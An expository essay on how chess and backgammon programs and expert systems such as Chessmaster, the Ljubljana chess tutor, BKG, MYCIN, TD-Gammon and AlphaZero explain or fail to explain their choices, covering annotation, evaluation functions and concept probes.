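Chess experts who cannot state the rules behind their judgement of a position can often still show the moves they have in mind. Annotators, who comment on finished games in books and magazines, do this by writing out variations, which are lines of moves that the players could have chosen but did not. They can explain why they reject a move by showing the reply that makes it lose.

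In chess notation, Nf3 means that a knight moves to the square f3. A move without a capital letter, such as a5, is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, + marks check, and # marks checkmate. Three dots before a move show that Black made it.

The chess historian Edward Winter describes a case from 1985 in which Garry Kasparov used a variation for one move and a judgement for another. Robert Hübner, playing Black against Kasparov, moved his queen back to d8 on his 14th turn. Raymond Keene, in *The Spectator*, called this inexplicable and asked why Hübner had not played 14...a5. Kasparov later answered with the variation 15 bxa5 Rxa5 16 Rxb6. White takes the pawn, Black's rook recaptures, and White's rook captures on b6, which a reader can check on a board. Kasparov defended the queen's retreat simply by calling it "an excellent positional idea". Positional reasons concern lasting features such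 as pawn structure, and a few captures rarely demonstrate these.

Kasparov thought that Hübner had lost the game on moves 27 and 30. Keene's column and the magazine *CHESS* had not commented on either move, so people also find it hard to choose which moves to discuss.

### The annotation award

The International Computer Chess Association's journal ran a competition for the best annotation program, with a first award for 1993. Sadikov, Možina and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Chess Tutor*, review the winners:

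| Year | Winner | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Chessmaster 4000 | Prose on practically every move | Mostly very simple remarks |
| 1994 | Innovation, the only entrant | Interesting comments | Relatively poor engine |
| 1995, 1996 | Fritz | Very strong engine, good analysis | Little prose |
| 1998 | Fritz | Good choice of moves and variations | Explained only tactics |

The engine is the part of a chess program that searches and evaluates. A better engine gives an annotator more reliable variations, but it doesn't supply any words. Fritz could therefore show exactly how a move lost a knight, but give only a number for a quiet move. Later, more text became available as an option. According to ChessBase's *Fritz 15 Help*, the program normally annotates with variations and symbols, and a "verbose" mode adds sentences such as "This throws away the game", which grades the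 move without giving a reason.

Chessmaster took its prose from a large stock of prepared text. In the forum thread *chess annotating/explaining software*, a poster who had some of the code for Chessmaster 9000 (2002) made a rough count and found well over 10,000 strings for annotating games and openings.

David Levy and Tony Marsland, who were on the award's jury, predicted in 1996 that if progress continued, programs would offer a very useful service to players of every strength by the end of the century. But when Sadikov and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had competed for the award since 1998.

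### When to comment, and with which line

An annotation program can decide when to comment by comparing two scores:

loss = score of the best move − score of the move played

Some chess annotation programs comment on a move only if it loses more than a set margin. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the free program Crafty, planned such a mode because the existing one produced a "barrage of info" on every move. In Crafty's annotation code, *annotate.c*, the user sets the margin, with 1.0 equal to a pawn. *Annotating a game*, a manual page for the chess database Scid, describes a similar threshold.

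A complete game annotated by Chessmaster 6000 shows how this worked in practice. Yao (1998), in *Chessmaster 6000 Important Features*, posted the program's comments on a game he had won as Black, together with its score and preferred line for each move. Subtracting successive scores gives the loss for each move. Leaving aside missed and permitted checkmates, the losses match the wording closely:

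| Chessmaster's wording | Loss in pawns | Number of moves | Variation given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism | up to 0.57 | most of the game | – |
| "Slightly better is ..." | 0.68 to 1.13 | 7 | No |
| "Better is ..." | 1.62 to 3.12 | 3 | Yes |
| "Much better is ..." | 10.96 | 1 | Yes |

The program also printed a total error for each player, 13.93 for White and 4.74 for Black. These totals equal the sums of the losses in the last two rows, so they leave out the seven "slightly better" moves, for which the program also gave no reason.

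The worst mistake was 34 Qxa6, in which White's queen took a pawn. Chessmaster commented "Uh-oh!" and gave a line of nine half-moves, starting with 34...c4 35 Qxc4 Nxc4. Black's pawn move blocks the queen's diagonal to f1, where Black's knight now threatens checkmate. White's best defense is to take the pawn, which loses the queen. Over the whole line, Chessmaster counted that White captures a knight and two pawns, while Black captures a queen, a bishop and two pawns. At the usual values (9 for a queen, 3 for a bishop or knight), White loses a net 9 points.

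When Chessmaster criticized a move, it supported the criticism with a line of play and a count of the captures in it. Its other remarks described single moves and could overlook what mattered about them. Its comment on 15 Nxb6 was that the move "takes the knight away from the edge of the board", although Black's rook captured that knight on the next move.

When a player makes a mistake, a program has two obvious lines to show: the best reply to the mistake and the continuation after the better move. Fritz also pointed out traps that the players had avoided, which requires choosing a move that nobody made. One way to find such a move is to search every move twice. If a capture looks good after a short search and bad after a long one, it will probably tempt a human reader, and the refuting line shows why it fails. ChessBase's *Continuous analysis with commentary*, from the handbook for Fritz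 21, builds its comments around the questions "Why doesn't ... work?" and "What is the threat?" A program can find a threat by letting one side make two moves in a row.

Deciding how long the line should be is harder. It must not stop in the middle of an exchange. If Chessmaster had ended its line when Black took the queen, the reader would not have seen White recapture the knight. After that recapture, a strong player needs no more moves, but a beginner may need to see Black win the bishop as well. Sadikov and colleagues treat the right length as depending on how well the reader plays.

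### What a variation proves

A single reply can refute a move, but the annotator must show that every answer to that reply fails to prove the refutation. In Yao's game, White met 34...c4 with 35 bxc4, which allowed 35...Nf1#. The annotator can prove 35 bxc4 a mistake by showing that one move, because White has no legal answer to checkmate.

The line against 34 Qxa6 proves less because it shows only one of White's answers to 34...c4, and White chose a different one. A complete proof is a tree with one move for the winning side in each position and every legal move for the defender. At Berliner's average of 35 moves per position, the proof of a win in which the defender moves twice contains 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines. Checks reduce this number sharply, and most of the remaining defenses fail in obvious ways, so annotators print one or two lines and the reader relies on the engine for the rest.

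Still, unlike QBKG's sentences, a tactical variation lets a player try his own defense on the board and look for the answer to it without knowing anything about the program's evaluation function.

A program can also end a line in a position with a known result. Sadikov and colleagues describe an explanation tool by Herbeck and Barth (1996) for chess endgames with up to four pieces. It followed the best line until it reached a position covered by one of its rules, then gave that rule as the explanation. One such rule says that White wins because his pawn promotes first, with check, and Black is badly placed. The builders had to write the rules by hand, and no such exact rules exist for the middle of a game.

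### A score of −0.39

Most moves neither win nor lose anything by force. Sadikov and colleagues ask how a player should interpret a score of −0.39. A score of −3 means roughly the loss of a knight, but 0.39 is less than the value of a pawn, which is the least material a player can lose.

An engine's score for a position is the value of the last position in its best line. A reader who plays through that line to learn why a position is scored −0.39 therefore reaches another quiet position with the same score, and still doesn't know why it is worse.

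Yao's game contains a case like this. Chessmaster scored 16 Bd2 at +0.52, but White played 16 b3, after which the best line was worth −0.61. The program printed only "Slightly better is Bd2". In the line after 16 b3, Black takes a pawn, a rook and a bishop, while White takes a knight, a rook and a pawn, so each side gains 9 points and material is still even. The line after 16 Bd2 also ends with even material. The difference of 1.13 pawns must come from how the evaluation function rates the two final positions, so a reader who saw both lines in full would still not know why 16 Bd2 scored higher.

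Sadikov and colleagues sketch the comment they would like for −0.39. The player has both his bishops and a safer king, but this does not make up for two isolated pawns, which no neighboring pawn can protect, and a strong enemy knight on d3. With invented values, the score could break down like this:

| Feature | Value in pawns |
|---|---|
| Pair of bishops | +0.30 |
| Safer king | +0.15 |
| Two isolated pawns | −0.40 |
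| Enemy knight on d3 | −0.44 |
| Total | −0.39 |

The reasons are in the evaluation function, where Berliner and Ackley had found QBKG's.

### The automated chess tutor

Sadikov, Bratko and their colleagues at the University of Ljubljana built their tutor on top of Crafty, leaving the engine essentially unchanged. Crafty's evaluation function is a weighted sum of features. The tutor takes the move under discussion, lets Crafty find the best line after it, and compares each feature at the two ends:

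change in a feature = value at the end of the line − value at the start

Both positions must be quiet, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange is unreliable. The tutor turns each change in features between them into a raw comment, such as "The move aims to centralize the Knight". These comments give the player's reasons for aiming for the position that the variation reaches.

About 25 rules written by two chess experts then improve the raw comments. Some remove pairs of comments that balance each other, for instance when both sides get a rook onto an open file. Others correct misleading names. For example, Crafty has a feature that lowers a bishop's value when pawns of its own side stand on squares of the bishop's color. The feature's score also improves when the bishop leaves the board, so a rule changes the comment to "Bad Bishop was exchanged". The remaining rules combine features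 into concepts that players use, such as an active pair of bishops.

The main example comes from a 1994 game between Kasparov and Alexei Shirov. Crafty scored Shirov's 16...Nc5 at +0.43, slightly better for White, and preferred 16...Ra7, which led to −0.01 after ten more half-moves. Over that line the features changed as follows:

| In Black's favor | Points | In White's favor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
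| King tropism (closeness of pieces to the enemy king) | 51 | Black loses the pair of bishops | 20 |
| Pawn structure | 27 | White's bishop is more mobile | 12 |
| White loses a knight outpost | 15 | Black's pawns hamper his bishop | 12 |
| White's back rank is weaker | 12 | Black's back rank is weaker | 12 |
| White's knights are less central | 6 | White's bishop is better placed | 10 |
| | | Black's bishops are less mobile | 6 |
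| Total | 111 | Total | 72 |

After applying the rules, the tutor lists Black's gains as better pawns, more active pieces and the removal of a strong knight, and the drawbacks as the loss of the bishop pair and the improvement in White's bishop. This reads much better than eleven raw comments, and it covers the positional factors that Fritz left out.

But the rules removed the largest change in the table, the 51 points for king tropism. The tutor mentions an attack on the king only if king tropism and king safety together exceed 60 points, and here they didn't. Without tropism, Black's gains come to 60 and White's to 72, so the remaining changes favor White. The remark about active pieces may cover some of the tropism change, since the example doesn't show how the tutor measures activity. If it doesn't, the commentary omits the change that made the total favor Black, an omission that QBKG's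 thresholds could also cause.

The second example shows that a comment can name the right features without showing how much they matter. In a 1991 game against Jan Timman, Nigel Short played 17 Bc4 instead of winning a pawn. The grandmaster John Nunn agreed with Short, because after losing the pawn Black would have had reasonable drawing chances from his good development and active bishops. The tutor preferred to win the pawn, and commented that Black gained the pair of bishops and improved them. Sadikov and colleagues take this to mean that the tutor and Nunn essentially agreed about Black's compensation. But the two preferred different moves, and the tutor's comment gives no reason to think that the pawn is worth more than the bishops.

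### Before and after, or this move and that one

QBKG compared the positions immediately after two alternative moves. The tutor compares the position before a move with the position several moves later, so its list can include changes that would have happened anyway. In the Shirov example, Black removes the strong knight three moves after 16...Ra7. If Black could also have removed it after 16...Nc5, its removal is no reason to prefer the rook move.

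To find the reasons for a preference, the tutor could run the procedure for both moves and subtract one set of changes from the other. The starting position then cancels out:

(end of line A − start) − (end of line B − start) = end of line A − end of line B

This applies QBKG's comparison to the ends of two lines. Sadikov and colleagues planned to compare a bad move with the best one, but described this part of the tutor as "highly experimental". They had not decided whether it was better to compare the bad move with the best move or with a good move more similar to it.

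Looking ahead also creates a problem that QBKG did not have. Suppose a careless pawn move gives Black a strong square for his knight, and Black later trades the knight for a bishop, damaging White's pawns. The knight is gone by the end of the line, so the tutor attributes the lost bishop and damaged pawns to the pawn move, whereas a teacher would point to the strong square. Ending the line earlier would leave the knight on that square, but in other positions it would cut off an exchange.

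Sadikov and colleagues demonstrated the tutor on positions from grandmaster games and judged its commentary "rather intelligent". They did not report a success rate over many positions, as Berliner and Ackley had for QBKG, or test whether players learned from the comments.

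## What an explanation of a move can and cannot justify

The Ljubljana tutor and John Nunn cited the same features of Short's position but preferred different moves. A list of gains and losses does not show that the gains outweigh the losses. If a user keeps asking why they do, a program's final answer is some version of "it seemed best under the circumstances", meaning that the chosen move got the highest score.

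This answer has a little content, since it rules out, for example, a random choice or a move copied from a book of openings. But like the answer of Davis's chess program, which "picked the best choice", it does not explain what the choosing involved. According to *Explanation*, a better account should be detailed enough to make each operation understandable, which for a chess program might mean describing the search and the evaluation function. A list of the machine's register operations would be too detailed, since it would no longer be about chess. The account must also cover everything that affected the result.

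If a program's evaluation function is what Klein called a black box, the program can report only how it ranked the moves. QBKG could report more because it had a concept tree, but readers can easily overestimate what its reasons establish.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a program states that it prefers play A to play B because A is better at blocking. A reader could take this sentence to make any of four claims:

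| Claim | What would support it | Does QBKG's output support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program ranked A above B | The two totals | Yes |
| Blocking made the difference | The differences between the plays, and a check that the ranking depends on blocking | Partly |
| Blocking deserves the weight it got | Evidence about backgammon from outside the comparison | No |
| A is in fact better than B | Many games played out from both positions | Only as far as the program's record deserves trust |

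QBKG's comparison showed which concepts differed between two plays and by how much. Removing a concept from the total shows whether the ranking depended on it. In the 5-1 position, the six differences that Berliner listed favor BKG's play over 13/8, 10/9 by a total of 13 points. Without containment the total is −33, and without attack it is −3, so the ranking depended on both.

The same arithmetic shows how far each weight could be wrong before the two plays came out equal:

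| Term | Difference | Change in weight that would make the plays equal |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | +46 | 28% lower |
| Attack | +16 | 81% lower |
| Home board | −14 | 93% higher |
| Defensive situation | −14 | 93% higher |
| Long-term position | −13 | 100% higher |
| Safety | −8 | 163% higher |

A program with a concept tree could calculate these margins and print them. A player who doubted the play would then know to check containment first, because a fairly small error there would change the ranking. But the margins do not show whether the weight on containment is right. To test that, someone would have to play out positions that differ mainly in containment and count the wins.

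A program with a good record gives some evidence for a move just by choosing it. By Berliner's own analysis, BKG found the best play in 89% of its unforced situations against Villa. But people mostly want an explanation when they disagree with the program, and its record in disagreements can be much worse. Berliner felt able to judge eight of BKG's disagreements with Villa, and he sided with Villa in seven. A player weaker than Villa would have had more reason to defer to BKG, but he could not have worked out how much more from the 89% figure.

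### A fluent account of a disputed play

Storer called BKG's play of the double 2 in the last game a blunder. BKG was holding a back game, and it moved three pieces from the 22 point to the 20 point and one from the 3 point to the 1 point, which gave up the back game and started a race for home. Berliner's explanation is clear and sounds expert. He wrote that a back game is useless without a strong home board, and that a player who keeps the back game anyway risks losing a gammon. He thought a non-expert might be tempted by 22/20, 6/4, 6/2, which keeps the back game.

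The backgammon writer Barclay Cooke preferred that play, which would have damaged BKG's home board but kept both of its defensive points. In *The Computers*, Cooke (1980) pointed out that BKG's choice left it 35 pips, or steps, behind in the race with Villa to roll. He thought that the hold on the 22 point made the gammon threat "largely an illusion". BKG won the race, and with it the match, but Cooke wrote that this "in no way justifies its play".

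The score of the match helps to show what the two men would have needed to know. BKG led 5–1 in a match to seven, and the stake had been doubled to two points. A win would end the match, an ordinary loss would make the score 5–3, and a lost gammon would make it 5–5. Assume that BKG would go on to win the match two times in three from 5–3 and half the time from 5–5. If W is its chance of winning the game and G its chance of losing a gammon, its chance of winning the match is:

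W + ⅔(1 − W − G) + ½G = ⅔ + W/3 − G/6

On these assumptions, an extra win is worth twice as much as an avoided gammon, so Cooke's play would be better if it lost fewer than two extra gammons for each extra game it won. Neither Berliner nor Cooke estimated either number. Both relied on principles that are sound in general, but those principles favored different plays.

BKG certainly ranked its own play first, but it is less clear that the weak home board and the danger of a gammon were the reason. Berliner wrote that BKG "realized" this, but his article, unlike his paper on the 5-1 play, gives no values for the terms. If Cooke was right, BKG gave these dangers too much weight or missed something else, yet Berliner's explanation would sound just as convincing.

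### A good move chosen for a bad reason

Conversely, a faulty evaluation function can produce a good move. BKG's choice between 9/5, 9/7 and 5/1, 4/2 in the first game illustrates this too, with two invented functions and invented units of future risk. The sound function subtracts 2 points for each roll that hits and 1 point for each unit of future risk. The faulty one applies the same penalty for hitting rolls, but it ignores future risk and subtracts 5 points for each piece moved to the 1 or 2 point, which is far too much.

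| Play | Hitting rolls | Future risk | Pieces moved to the 1 or 2 point | Sound total | Faulty total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/5, 9/7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | −28 | −26 |
| 5/1, 4/2 | 11 | 12 | 2 | −34 | −32 |

Both functions prefer the correct play by 6 points, so they would score equally on a test that checked only the chosen move.

Suppose that in another position the two plays have the same hitting rolls and deep pieces as before, but the future risk is 2 after either play. The sound function scores the safer play −24 and the riskier one −28, so it switches to the safer play. The faulty function's totals do not change, so it still makes the riskier play for no good reason.

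A faithful explanation in the first position would have been that 9/5, 9/7 was slightly more dangerous but kept two pieces off the lowest points. A strong player would have agreed with the move but objected to the reason. That would have exposed the fault, and the programmer could have corrected the weight before it caused a mistake.

### Accuracy and reconstruction

Davis ranked accuracy above comprehensibility partly because he wanted TEIRESIAS to help programmers find errors. The two aims sometimes conflicted. According to *Explanation*, MYCIN used some nonstandard mechanisms for the first eight or nine questions of a consultation, although those questions looked like all the others. A physician who typed WHY at that stage could uncover some perplexing operations. Davis left these operations visible, even though explaining the good reasons for them to someone who did not program would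 have taken a long discussion.

QBKG's builders made more concessions to the reader. By Davis's standard, keeping the commentary short did not justify the false statement about Move 2 in the 6-1 position.

Wick and Thompson defended the opposite approach, reconstructive explanation, which leaves explaining to a separate component. They argued, in Lacave and Díez's summary, that people also don't describe every step when they explain how they solved a problem. Their prototype, REX, took clues about the reasoning from an expert system and filtered them. It then searched a separate body of knowledge for concepts that would justify the remaining clues, and put the result into English.

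When asked about 9/5, 9/7, a component of this kind could improve on the faulty backgammon function by explaining that the pieces on the 9 point would have been hard to bring home safely. This would teach a student the right lesson, but a programmer would wrongly conclude that the function measured future risk, and would not notice the fault until it caused a bad move.

Lacave and Díez argue that expert systems need explanations because without them users cannot reject wrong recommendations and hesitate to accept right ones. A component that looks for the best argument for whatever move the program has chosen helps only with acceptance. For BKG's double 2, it might have produced Berliner's paragraph, which, if Cooke was right, would have made a bad play more convincing to students.

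This problem is more serious when the program's clues place fewer limits on the explanation. A component that may use any sound argument about backgammon is a commentator. If it may only add background to concepts that affected the choice, it can teach more than a trace does without hiding much. It could also distinguish the program's reasons from those it added, and report when it found no good argument for a move. A program can keep an exact record of what it did, so it is a weak defense to say that human explanations are often reconstructions too. Researchers met the same issue decades later when they tested language models' explanations for faithfulness.

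### Knowledge that stays with the programmer

A program can describe its steps accurately without giving any reason for them. William Swartout found this problem in an MIT program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in only slightly larger amounts. The program could describe its own code in English, reporting, for example, that if a patient had too much calcium in his blood, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout objected that the program could not state the medical reason, which is that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm.

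In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain it himself. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmers had used such knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

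His remedy, the XPLAIN system, had a computer write the advice program and record its reasons. People supplied a domain model of facts, such as that raised calcium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and a set of methods called domain principles. One principle was that the program should reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a factor that worsens the drug's harmful effects.

An automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the model for conditions that could cause the same dangerous changes as too much digitalis. It found high calcium and low potassium, among others, and wrote code to check for each. It stored every step in a tree. When a physician asked why the program was lowering a dose, XPLAIN could trace the instruction back through the tree to the principle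 and the fact behind it.

A backgammon program could use the same method. Its model might include the fact that being hit does little harm when the opponent's home board is weak, and one of its principles might be to accept more risk when the possible harm is small. In the 6-1 position, it could then have given Holland's reason for accepting the danger, a reason that QBKG's commentary left out.

But a principle of this kind justifies only the direction of an adjustment. If calcium makes digitalis more dangerous, that is a reason to lower the dose, but not to multiply it by 0.75 instead of 0.7 or 0.8. Backgammon players rarely dispute the direction. They all agree that being hit is bad and containing an enemy piece is good, but they argue about how much each is worth.

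XPLAIN also depends on the builder having a reason to record. Berliner reported that BKG 8.0 took about 30 months of work and the versions with SNAC another 13. Much of this work was trial and error. He planned to improve the program by collecting many similar positions and adjusting its functions until it responded correctly in each. The reason for a weight set this way is that the program then chose correctly. That is a respectable reason if the program also does well on new positions, but it is not a principle of backgammon. Berliner had even less evidence for positions between the known cases, and he conceded that the smooth transitions there were "not clearly derivable from the data".

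Even a complete record of principles would not always settle which move is better, as the dispute over the double 2 shows.

### What a rule leaves out

William Clancey found that MYCIN's rules needed no less justification than a numerical weight, even though they came from medical experts and were written in medical terms. He learned this through GUIDON, his program that used the rules to tutor medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) called it "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

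One of Clancey's examples is a rule about patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids. If the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial, the rule suggests three kinds of bacteria, with certainty factors of .4, .2 and .1. MYCIN could print this rule, but it could not explain that the steroids matter because they weaken the body's defenses. Clancey called this kind of knowledge "support". He noted that an expert who knows the justification for a rule can break it in an unusual case, but a student who knows only the rule can't tell when it stops applying.

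The rules also left out strategy, the plan behind the order of the work. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. This order, from general to specific, is sensible, but MYCIN followed it only because an expert had written the rule's conditions that way. Elsewhere the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number than another. Davis had already admitted that experts wrote some rules to exploit the way MYCIN processed them, and that the system had no record of which ones.

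Clancey and his colleagues responded with NEOMYCIN, a new version that stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts. In an example from *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983), NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and the user types WHY. The program answers that it is trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking generally into the patient's medical history, and that there are still general questions that could help. MYCIN would have printed a rule about a particular disease.

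An explanation that states the program's general strategy is a better answer for a student, who can use the strategy with other patients. It still describes what the program does, but at a higher level. To justify the strategy, someone would have to show that physicians who start with general questions make better diagnoses. But a general strategy is easier to check than a single step, because people can compare it with many cases.

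### Klein's attempt to ground the weights

Strategy and supporting facts do not determine how much one consideration should count against another. Klein looked for an answer in decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose among alternatives. His additive value model, the weighted sum in the broken printer example, has the same form as BKG's early linear polynomial, but in decision analysis the weights have a definite meaning, which is how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

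In Klein's example of the computer operator, the formula gave a weight of 0.4 to the extra delay and 0.3 to the cost of materials. Suppose that each score runs evenly from 0 for the worst case to 1 for the best, that the delay can be up to 60 minutes, and that materials can cost up to $30. One minute of delay then counts for 0.4/60, or about 0.0067, and one dollar counts for 0.3/30, or 0.01. Under these weights, saving a dollar is worth a delay of a minute and a half. The operator can accept or reject this exchange, but Heur's weights could not be translated into one like it.

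Klein's proposed program, UTIL, would explain a choice and then help the user change the weights if the explanation was unconvincing. This suits a computer center well, because how long a delay is worth a dollar depends on what the people in charge care about. If they have thought the trade-off over and still accept it, little needs justifying except the forecasts of delay and cost.

Backgammon players share the aim of winning as many points as possible. The weight on a blockade reflects a belief about how well blockades serve that aim, and the belief can be wrong even if every expert shares it. Klein listed changes in experts' attitudes among the reasons for revising a model. Such a change would be a good reason to revise a preference about delays, but it would not make blockades more effective.

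Using fixed weights also assumes that the rate at which one factor trades off against another stays the same whatever happens to the other factors. This is roughly true of delay and paper costs but not of backgammon, so Berliner introduced application coefficients. Klein's theory could give a clear meaning to the fixed weights that Berliner had abandoned, but it did not explain how the variable weights in BKG should change.

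### In defense of modest reasons

Berliner thought that neither programs nor people could usually prove a choice of move right. His *Making Judgments* distinguishes reasoning, where an answer is correct or incorrect, from judgement, where several answers may be adequate. In chess, he wrote, a procedure for deciding which of two positions is better exists in principle but would take far too long to carry out. The best players stand out because they can reliably judge small differences that nobody can derive step by step.

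Human experts in such fields often give reasons no fuller than QBKG's. Kasparov did so for Hübner's queen move, and Berliner did so when he explained why BKG's first choice in the 5-1 position was better than its second. It would be unfair to reject a program's explanation because it lacks a proof that no grandmaster could supply, although people can at least point to their results and to other players who agree with them.

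A stated reason is also useful because people can challenge it. If Berliner had written only that BKG's double 2 scored highest, Cooke could have disagreed with the play but not with the thinking behind it. Because Berliner mentioned the danger of a gammon, Cooke could reply that the 22 point made this danger small, and anyone with a board and enough time could test that by playing the position out. Readers can also count the hitting rolls to check QBKG's mistaken claim that Move 2 had nothing to recommend it.

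Such an argument is limited to the questions the program can answer. Swartout observed that physicians question a consultant's advice, asking whether he considered some factor and how a finding affected his conclusion. A concept tree contains the information needed to answer both questions, but not to settle a player's objection that the program overrates containment. In a program like Klein's UTIL, the player could lower the weight on containment by a third and see BKG's ranking of the two 5-1 plays reverse, but he would still have to play out both positions to learn whether the new ranking was better.

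## Explaining players that learned their own evaluation

A player can lower the weight on containment in a formula like QBKG's only because a person made containment a separate, named term. In the late 1980s, backgammon programs began to learn their evaluation functions, first from expert examples and then from their own games. These programs eventually played much better than BKG, but they had no named terms to print in an explanation.

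### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro built both programs around a neural network, a formula made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target.

Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games. Its inputs were the number of pieces on each point and a few hand-designed features. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) rates it as a strong intermediate player. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

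TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. Its outputs estimated how likely each side was to win a single game or a gammon, and it made the move with the best expected result. If its estimate of White's chances rose from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, it adjusted the weights to rate the earlier position slightly higher in future. For one output, the rule is:

change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

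Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, α is a small constant, and ∇Yₖ shows how each weight affects the estimate at step k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the result replaces the next estimate.

Given only the raw board, a network with 40 hidden units matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features took TD-Gammon well past it. Tesauro reports these results against world-class players:

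| Version | Games | Net points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 |

These are small samples for a dice game, but expert analysis supported the results. Kit Woolsey, who had criticized BKG's lack of look-ahead, wrote that TD-Gammon's positional judgment was "far better than mine".

TD-Gammon's outputs also provided the scale of expected points that Berliner and Ackley had wanted for QBKG. Its estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is too much for choosing between close plays. But the candidate positions in a decision are so similar that their errors were nearly the same and cancelled when the positions were compared. TD-Gammon could therefore estimate well how much better one play was than another, but it could not explain why.

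QBKG's builders decided what each concept in the tree would measure. TD-Gammon's training rule rewarded only better predictions, so a hidden unit did not have to measure any single thing that a player would recognize. Tesauro found patterns in the hidden units' weights that roughly resembled useful features, but the resemblance was too rough for a program to print them as reasons. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski's earlier paper on a forerunner of Neurogammon, called the analysis of such weights "an exceedingly difficult problem". The network in its weight diagram had no hidden units, so each input had a single weight leading straight to the output.

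TD-Gammon first learned concepts whose value is constant, such as that blots are bad. Later it learned that the 7 point is valuable while several pieces still have to come home but a liability once all the others are home. Berliner could name the application coefficient responsible for such a change, but TD-Gammon spread the adjustment over its network.

Players learned from the program anyway, mostly through rollouts. For about 30 years, experts had played the 1 in an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point, where the opponent could easily hit it. In 1992 a TD-Gammon rollout showed that moving a piece from the 24 point to the 23 point was better. After the new play had some success in tournaments, the old one almost disappeared. The rollout justified the change but didn't explain why the new play was better, so players had to work that out themselves.

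### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without using human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result, which a search uses to explore lines of play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether this network contained concepts that human chess players use.

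They used probes. A probe is a small formula that tries to read a concept from the activations, or unit outputs, in one layer of a network. Building one takes four steps:

1. Write a function that calculates the concept for any position, such as how mobile a side's pieces are.
2. Run the network on many positions and record the activations in the chosen layer.
3. Fit a weighted sum of those activations to the concept's values, without changing the network.
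4. Test the weighted sum on new positions.

If the probe predicts well, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe has to be simple, because a complex one might compute the concept itself. Each of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384 activations, so McGrath and colleagues penalized large weights, which made the probe rely on only a few activations. They also ran the test on the raw board and on an untrained network, because if a probe did equally well there, its success on AlphaZero would not show that AlphaZero had learned the concept.

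The team took the concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and from 116 functions it wrote. For most concepts, the team trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. It repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training. For concepts with a range of values, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

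*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the work, reports that probes for Stockfish's total evaluation scored above 0.75. They reached this score after ten layers, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Probes also did well at predicting whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move. Some concepts, many of them related to pawns, were barely detectable.

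The probes' mistakes suggest that AlphaZero's network had learned to look at least one move ahead. In the 12 positions where a probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula does not need to allow for such a capture, because its search follows exchanges to the end, but AlphaZero's network apparently did allow for it.

McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's expected result from named concepts alone. When the only inputs were the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the fitted weights were close to the values that chess players traditionally use. The resulting formula resembles BKG's early linear polynomial, with a weight for every named term. But it is separate from the network and only approximates it, and because its weights are constant, it could explain any particular move poorly.

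A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. The layer might contain something else that usually occurs with the concept, or later layers might not use the information. McGrath and colleagues state that their method shows correlation, not causation, and explain that an experiment is difficult because changing one concept can also change another. For example, if a queen is under attack and also shields the king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

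Researchers can also change the activations directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction of a concept vector, a list of weights for a layer's activations that represents one concept, and checked whether the network's moves changed. They tested this on sets of 100 puzzles, with each set covering a strategic theme that people had already named. Strengthening a theme helped the network solve that theme's puzzles, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had identified their themes most accurately. This is better evidence of influence than a probe alone, but it does not show that a theme determined the move AlphaZero would have made without the push.

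### Teaching unnamed concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones. Like QBKG, they compared something the program had chosen with something it had rejected, in this case whole lines of play from AlphaZero's search. They looked for a concept vector v that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

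v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

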